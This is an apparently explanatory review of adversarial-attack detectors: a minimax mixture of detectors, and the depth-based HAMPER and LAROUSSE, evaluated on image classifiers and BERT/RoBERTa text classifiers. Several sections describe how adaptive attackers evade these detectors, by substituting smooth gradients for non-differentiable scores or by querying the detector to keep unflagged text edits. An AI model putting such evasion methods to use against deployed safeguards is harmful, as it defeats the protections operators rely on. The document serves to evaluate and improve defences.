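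Detector k gives a probability pₖ that the input is adversarial. The combined probability p should not be far from any detector's output, since any of them might be the one to trust. For each input, the rule therefore chooses p to solve

min over p of max over k of KL(pₖ ‖ p)

where KL compares the two-way distributions (pₖ, 1 − pₖ) and (p, 1 − p). This is a tractable substitute for the original goal, which was to minimise the worst cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is at most a constant plus the quantity above.

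The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' outputs. If a detector is picked at random according to the weights, its verdict ("adversarial" or "clean") gives some information about which detector was picked. The best weights maximize this information, measured as mutual information. Finding them is equivalent to computing the capacity of a communication channel. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, long used for this in information theory, starts from equal weights and improves them step by step.

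Suppose four detectors output 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their plain average is 0.6, which has a KL divergence of 0.23 from the first detector and only 0.02 from the others. The minimax mixture gives about 0.715, with a divergence of 0.10 from all four. The first detector gets 54% of the weight and the other three share the rest, so a single alarm counts for more than it would in a plain average.

The rule also has the drawback of ignoring every output except the highest and the lowest. Each detector outputs a single probability, so the largest divergence always comes from one of those two. A single detector that is confident the input is clean has as much influence as one that is confident it is adversarial. For example, outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 combine to exactly 0.5, while their average is 0.7.

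Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida trained four small networks, each to detect PGD attacks made with one of MEAD's four objectives. The networks take only the classifier's raw outputs as input. The researchers compared the mixture with NSS under MEAD's scoring rule. Some of the CIFAR-10 results follow, again with AUROC first and the false-positive rate second.

| Norm and budget | Attacks per image | NSS | Mixture |
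|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 40 | 4 | 76.1% / 67.3% | 92.1% / 26.4% |
| L∞, 0.03125 | 12 | 83.0% / 55.3% | 82.3% / 59.8% |
| L∞, 0.0625 | 12 | 96.0% / 17.2% | 92.0% / 29.6% |
| L∞, 0.125 | 13 | 9.4% / 99.9% | 88.9% / 40.8% |
| L∞, 0.25 | 12 | 97.3% / 0.6% | 95.9% / 8.8% |
| L∞, 0.5 | 12 | 82.5% / 100.0% | 94.6% / 9.7% |

The mixture has a higher AUROC than NSS at every L1 budget, but a lower one, by up to 4 points, at three of the six L∞ budgets. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* highlights the largest gain, 79.5 points against thirteen simultaneous L∞ attacks, but the number of attacks explains little of that gain. NSS has an AUROC of 9.4% against the thirteen attacks together and also against Square Attack alone, where it nearly always scores attacked images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones. The mixture's AUROC against Square Attack alone is 91.2%.

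The budget of the training attacks also affects the comparison. The four networks were trained on attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.125, and NSS on attacks with a budget of 0.03125, after six values were tried for each method. When both are trained at 0.03125, the mixture still leads on attacks with an L1 budget of 40, by 80.8% to 76.1%. But on attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.0625, it falls to 69.0%, compared with 96.0% for NSS.

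The paper gives an upper bound on the error rate for attacks that no detector in the set was built to handle. One term in the bound is the distance between the new attack and the attacks the detectors were built for, which can be as large as 2. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when the new attack closely resembles the old ones.

### Attackers who know the detectors

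Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida argue that redundancy should protect the mixture, because designing an adaptive attack against many detectors could require too many resources to be practical. They leave this claim to future work, but they did test adaptive attacks, and the results are discouraging. Their attacker maximises the usual objective plus a weighted term for fooling a detector.

Even when the attacker targeted the detectors one at a time, the mixture's AUROC at the L1 budget of 40 fell from 92.1% to 54.4%, and its false-positive rate rose to 97.0%. At the L∞ budget of 0.03125, the AUROC fell from 82.3% to 45.3%. These figures are for a weight of 0.1, the most damaging value tried. With a weight of 10, the AUROC at the L1 budget was 72.9%, so testing only that weight would have made the defence look considerably better.

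At the same weight of 0.1, attacking all four detectors together did more damage than attacking them one at a time. The extra computation is probably small here, since the detectors are tiny networks attached to the classifier's output, and each attack step already has to compute a gradient through the much larger classifier. But the attacker needs access to every detector, and the defender can keep adding new ones. Training the four networks on adaptive attacks beforehand also helped the combination. With that training, the combination did much better than the best single network in a test at an L∞ budget of 0.25.

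Recent papers commonly test detectors against attackers who know the defence. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports separate tests for limited and perfect knowledge. In *USAD* (2026), the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's test statistic, so that each step moves towards an image that is both misclassified and unsuspicious. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses such joint attacks for its final evaluation, on the grounds that they can often bypass detectors that had seemed reliable. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests its detector against an attacker who knows about it and also, out of a concern similar to MEAD's, trains it on PGD alone and tests it on four other attacks.

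*RAID* (2025) found the same problem in a related task, detecting AI-generated images. The seven detectors it tested were generally not robust to white-box attacks, although their high accuracy on unaltered images had suggested otherwise. The attacks used perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, two and four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

An adaptive test can mislead if the attack is weak. Some defences merely hide the gradient the attacker needs, so the attack fails even though the defence is not robust. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds. It also warns that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker has full information.

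## Detecting attacks on images and text with halfspace-mass depth

HAMPER and LAROUSSE, two detectors that Piantanida and his co-authors published in 2023, detect attacks from a classifier's internal representations. An attack that changes the classifier's decision may give the input an unusual representation compared with those of the training data. Both detectors measure how unusual it is with a data depth, a score of how central a point is in a data set.

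In one dimension, the median is the deepest point and the extremes are the shallowest. Depth extends this ranking to many dimensions, where there is no obvious way to sort points. Depth differs from density, which KD-BU estimates, because a small, tight cluster at the edge of the data has high density but low depth.

John Tukey proposed the best-known depth in 1975. A halfspace is everything on one side of a straight cut, such as a line across a plane. Tukey's halfspace depth of a point is the smallest share of the data in any halfspace that contains the point. It is zero everywhere outside the data's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the data. If there are fewer data points than dimensions, the hull has no volume and nearly every location scores zero. This can easily happen with embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent inputs, because they can have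 more dimensions than there are data points.

### Halfspace-mass depth

Chen, Ting and colleagues (2015), in *Half-space mass*, replaced the smallest share with the average one. The halfspace-mass depth of a point x is the expected share of the data in a random halfspace that contains x:

D(x) = E[ P(H) ], with H drawn from the halfspaces containing x

P(H) is the share of the data in H, and the cuts must pass through a bounded region around the data. The algorithm that estimates this average repeats the following steps t times:

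1. Draw a random direction.
2. Draw a small random subsample of the data and project it onto that direction, so that each point becomes a single number.
3. Choose a random split from an interval centred halfway between the smallest and largest of these numbers. The interval is λ times as long as the gap between them.
4. Store the direction, the split, and the share of the subsample on each side.

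To score a new point, the algorithm projects it onto every stored direction, looks up the share on the side where the point falls, and averages these shares.

Suppose the data are the numbers 1 to 5, the subsample is the whole data set, and λ is 1, so that splits are uniform between 1 and 5. The points 3 and 10 then receive these scores:

| Split lies between | Share below | Share above | Point 3 | Point 10 |
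|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The points 5 and 1,000 also score 0.5, because a point beyond the data is on the same side of every split however far away it is. Distance matters more in many dimensions, because a point moving outwards leaves the data's range in more of the random directions.

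Chen and colleagues proved that the deepest point is unique unless all the data lie on a line, and that outliers can't move it arbitrarily far if they make up less than about half of the data. They also proved that the depth is concave in the region around the data, so it can't have two separate peaks, which is a drawback when the data form clusters. For example, with data at 0, 1, 9 and 10, the depth at 5, where there is no data, is 0.55, as high as at any of the data points. *Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) describes the same problem with Tukey's depth.

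### The Mahalanobis distance

The usual alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point z lies from the mean μ, relative to how widely the data spread in each direction. Its square is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Yoo and colleagues used this distance in 2022 to detect attacks on text, and LAROUSSE builds on their detector.

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) introduced LAROUSSE in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*. They prefer halfspace-mass depth to the Mahalanobis distance mainly because it needs no covariance matrix. The standard version of BERT, a language model, represents a text with 768 numbers, so the Mahalanobis distance requires estimating a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries and then inverting it. Halfspace-mass depth also does not assume that the data are Gaussian. But neither measure suits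 a class whose embeddings form several clusters, because the Mahalanobis distance has ellipsoidal contours around a single centre, and halfspace-mass depth, being concave, also has only one centre.

Colombo and colleagues also found that the depth was faster to compute than the Mahalanobis distance. In their timing test, they scored one point against newly generated data sets, so the times seem to include estimating and inverting Σ, which a detector in use does only once. After that, the Mahalanobis distance takes about 590,000 multiplications per text, while projecting onto LAROUSSE's 10,000 directions takes 7.7 million. Both are small next to the billions that BERT needs to process the text.

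### HAMPER

Picot, Granese and colleagues (2023) introduced HAMPER, the detector for images, in *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*. They evaluated it as a supervised detector on four data sets and report that it outperformed the best competing method on three of them.

| Data | Gain in AUROC | Reduction in false positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 13.1% | 29.0% |
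| CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 49.0% |

If these gains are in percentage points, the best competitor on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of at most 77.4% and flagged at least 49% of the clean images. HAMPER therefore beat methods that were far from usable on that data set, but the gains alone don't show whether HAMPER is usable.

Picot's *HAMPER* code comes with one sample result, for PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03125. The detector has an AUROC of 100%, with no false positives when it detects 95% of attacks. The run uses a mode called "attack-aware", which presumably means that the detector trained on the same attack, the easiest case for a supervised detector. LID, which also trained on PGD attacks of this size, did worse than chance in MEAD at the same budget.

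*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, a more recent paper, reports its tests on unfamiliar attacks separately from its tests on the type of attack the detector was trained on.

McGill University's *PhD defence of Marine Picot* (2023) presents data depth as a simple alternative to detectors that rely on heavy training and ad hoc heuristics. Picot uses it in her thesis for both supervised and unsupervised detection. LAROUSSE, the text detector, is unsupervised.

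### Attacks on text

An attacker can add 0.03 to a pixel value, but no word is 3% away from "good". Nearly every edit to a text is visible, and changing one word can reverse the meaning. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review and the classifier changes its answer from positive to negative, the classifier is right. Colombo and colleagues therefore define a text attack by similarity of meaning, without a perturbation budget. The attacker looks for the text x′ that solves

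max SIM(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Some attacks approximate the similarity SIM by counting single-character edits, and others by comparing the embeddings of words or sentences. These measures are imperfect, so an attack can count as successful even when a reader would say the meaning has changed.

Colombo and colleagues built a benchmark, STAKEOUT, from nine such attacks. Three alter characters: Pruthi imitates common typing errors, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug swap, delete or replace letters. The other six replace words. PWWS takes synonyms from a dictionary database, BAE uses BERT to propose replacements, and IGA searches for them with a genetic algorithm. Kuleshov, TextFooler and an adjusted version of TextFooler choose words with embeddings similar to the original word's.

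The attacks target classifiers built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar language model. On the SST-2 and IMDB data sets, the classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative, and on AG News they sort news items by topic. They are 91.9% to 94.7% accurate on clean texts. For each test, Colombo and colleagues drew two separate groups of texts. They attacked one group, keeping only the successful attacks, and used the other as the clean examples.

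### How LAROUSSE works and what it detects

LAROUSSE takes the classifier's last-layer embedding of a text and computes the embedding's halfspace-mass depth among those of the training texts from the predicted class. It flags the text if the depth is at or below a threshold γ. For example, when an attack makes the classifier misclassify a positive review as negative, LAROUSSE compares the altered review with genuine negative ones. Treating each class separately also avoids some of the problems caused by clusters.

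Colombo and colleagues compared halfspace-mass depth with the Mahalanobis distance and with a score that flags improbably worded texts using GPT-2, an early language model. They applied the depth and the distance to both the embedding and the logits, the classifier's raw output for each class. Each table cell gives the AUROC and then the false-positive rate at 90% detection, a more lenient setting than the 95% used for HAMPER.

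| Detector | BERT | RoBERTa | AG News | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.1% / 58.4% | 77.7% / 56.0% | 84.1% / 41.5% | 71.7% / 63.8% | 74.3% / 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis, embedding | 88.8% / 49.7% | 89.9% / 44.1% | 92.5% / 37.2% | 93.6% / 30.5% | 82.4% / 71.3% |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 90.1% / 32.3% | 90.0% / 31.9% | 94.8% / 23.9% | 94.2% / 18.6% | 81.6% / 52.4% |
| LAROUSSE (embedding) | 92.0% / 32.1% | 93.4% / 29.0% | 92.8% / 39.8% | 96.6% / 14.5% | 88.7% / 42.8% |
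| Halfspace mass, logits | 91.9% / 35.8% | 92.8% / 32.1% | 91.9% / 46.1% | 96.7% / 12.8% | 88.6% / 42.4% |

LAROUSSE has the best overall averages, but its advantage in false positives depends on the version of the Mahalanobis detector used for comparison. On BERT, its false-positive rate is 17.6 points lower than that of the version that uses the embedding, but only 0.2 points lower than that of the version that uses the logits. Switching the Mahalanobis detector from the embedding to the logits therefore reduces false positives nearly as much as replacing it with LAROUSSE.

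On AG News, the Mahalanobis distance on the logits does better than LAROUSSE, with 23.9% false positives against 39.8%. The logits may carry more information on AG News because it has four classes, while the film reviews have two. LAROUSSE's lead comes from the reviews, especially the short ones in SST-2, where all the detectors do badly.

Results also vary widely between attacks and between samples of clean texts. On SST-2, the false-positive rate ranges from under 10% for the adjusted TextFooler to over 70% for Pruthi's typing errors. For two of the attacks on IMDB, the rate shifts by more than 30 points depending on which clean texts Colombo and colleagues sampled. Given this variation, a difference of 0.2 points between two averages means little.

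They conclude that attacks on words are harder to detect than attacks on characters, but their averages for each attack on BERT show the opposite. The halfspace-mass detector's false-positive rate averages 50% over the three character attacks and 31% over the six word attacks. The rate is highest for the Pruthi attack, at 68.9%, where even the Mahalanobis distance on the embedding does slightly better, at 67.0%.

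The GPT-2 detector is the weakest overall, but it beats LAROUSSE, the halfspace-mass detector, against DeepWordBug on BERT, with 38.8% false positives compared with 48.8%. This is probably because scrambled letters make a text very improbable. Against BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model, GPT-2 has 73.0% false positives and LAROUSSE has 22.9%. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different scores, the problem that the minimax mixture addresses. STAKEOUT scores each attack separately, so LAROUSSE would probably do worse under the all-or-nothing rule of Granese and colleagues.

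### Is it free of hyperparameters?

Colombo and colleagues describe LAROUSSE as "hyperparameter-free", but it has three fixed settings: 10,000 directions, subsamples of 32 texts and λ = 0.5. They say the approximation is not very sensitive to these settings. That is plausible for the number of directions, since adding more only makes the average more precise.

The choice of λ matters more. Chen and colleagues write that λ should be at least 1, so that the splits cover the whole range of the data. With λ = 0.5, the splits come only from the middle half, which in the example with the numbers 1 to 5 lies between 2 and 4. The point 3 would then score 0.6, and 4, 5 and 10 would all score 0.5, so the detector could no longer tell a fairly ordinary point from an extreme one in that direction. Averaging over 10,000 directions makes up for some of this loss, and the setting may work well in practice.

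The paper calls the threshold γ a hyperparameter. An operator who has only clean texts can set γ to flag, say, 5% of them, but cannot know what share of attacks the detector will then catch. The false-positive rates in the table assume a threshold that catches exactly 90% of attacks, and finding that threshold requires examples of attacks. LAROUSSE's score still needs no training on attacks, and the detector's settings stay the same across all the experiments.

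### Does a missing gradient protect the detector?

Both papers present the depth's lack of a gradient as a defence. Each stored split adds one of two fixed numbers to the score, depending on which side of the split the input falls. A tiny change to the input usually crosses no split, so the score stays the same and its gradient is zero. An attacker who follows gradients then can't tell which way to move. The Mahalanobis distance has a useful gradient everywhere except at the mean.

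But the steps come from estimating the depth with a finite number of splits. The exact depth of a continuous distribution is smooth, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is concave by differentiating it twice. In one dimension, with splits uniform between r₁ and r₂, its slope is

D′(x) = (1 − 2F(x)) / (r₂ − r₁)

where F(x) is the share of the data below x. The formula also holds between the data points in the example. At 3.5, three of the five numbers lie below, so the slope is (1 − 1.2)/4 = −0.05, and an attacker there would learn to move down towards 3. In many dimensions, the attacker can average such slopes over many directions. The more directions the detector uses, the more closely its score follows the smooth depth, and the better this gradient works as a guide.

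Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that attackers can use this kind of substitution, replacing a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation, to get past defences that merely hide the gradient. Colombo and colleagues cite that paper among work on adaptive attacks, but still describe non-differentiability as an extra layer of security.

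Keeping the random directions secret would probably not help much either. An attacker with similar training data could draw 10,000 other directions and obtain nearly the same scores, because both sets estimate the same average. Carlini and Wagner considered this kind of limited-knowledge attacker in 2017.

For text the argument is weaker still, because attackers don't need gradients. The attacks in STAKEOUT test edits on the classifier, with an average of 800 tries. An attacker could also query the detector during this search and keep only edits that change the classifier's decision without being flagged. A smooth score would make this easier, but it is enough to see LAROUSSE's depth, or even just its verdict.

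An adaptive attack on LAROUSSE could still fail. The attacker has to find a text that keeps the original meaning, changes the decision and lands near the centre of the wrong class, and few texts may meet all three conditions. Colombo and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, and the attackers in STAKEOUT ignore the detector, so their results do not show whether an adaptive attack would succeed.

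### Later work on depth and internal representations

Colombo and colleagues also measured how far apart clean and attacked texts are at each layer. The last layers separated them better than the first, though the best layer depended on the data set. The team proposed combining several layers. Later work on images uses similar ideas. *A Few Large Shifts* finds that adversarial changes leave the early layers of an image classifier largely intact but cause sharp deviations in deeper layers. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, build a detector on this difference between layers and apply it to images, video and audio. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) adds small auxiliary networks to the intermediate layers to make attacked inputs stand out, without using examples of attacks. It reports better F1-scores than existing unsupervised detectors against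 four attacks.

Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, who list HAMPER among the applications of data depth, show that Tukey's depth measures how hard it is to separate a point from the data. If the point has one label and the data another, with half the total weight on each, the point's depth is twice the smallest error a linear classifier can achieve. A point outside the data can be separated without error, so its depth is zero. A central point has greater depth because any linear classifier that labels it correctly also mislabels many data points.

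Replacing the linear classifier with a more flexible one gives new depths that can follow clusters, which halfspace-mass depth and Tukey's depth cannot do. On 400 points in two groups, four such depths were high at the centre of each group. But some of the new depths change smoothly with the input, so a detector built on them could not rely on a missing gradient. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi tested them on anomaly detection, where no attacker is trying to manipulate the score.

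LAROUSSE cannot be applied directly to large language models that write free text, because it needs a predicted class and training texts from that class. Attacks on chatbots also differ in that the attacker can write the whole prompt and need not preserve the meaning of an original text. Colombo and colleagues name text generation as a future extension. The GPT-2 score would be easier to apply to chatbots because it needs no classes, but its AUROC against BAE is only 68% to 69%, which suggests that it would miss many attacks written in fluent language.
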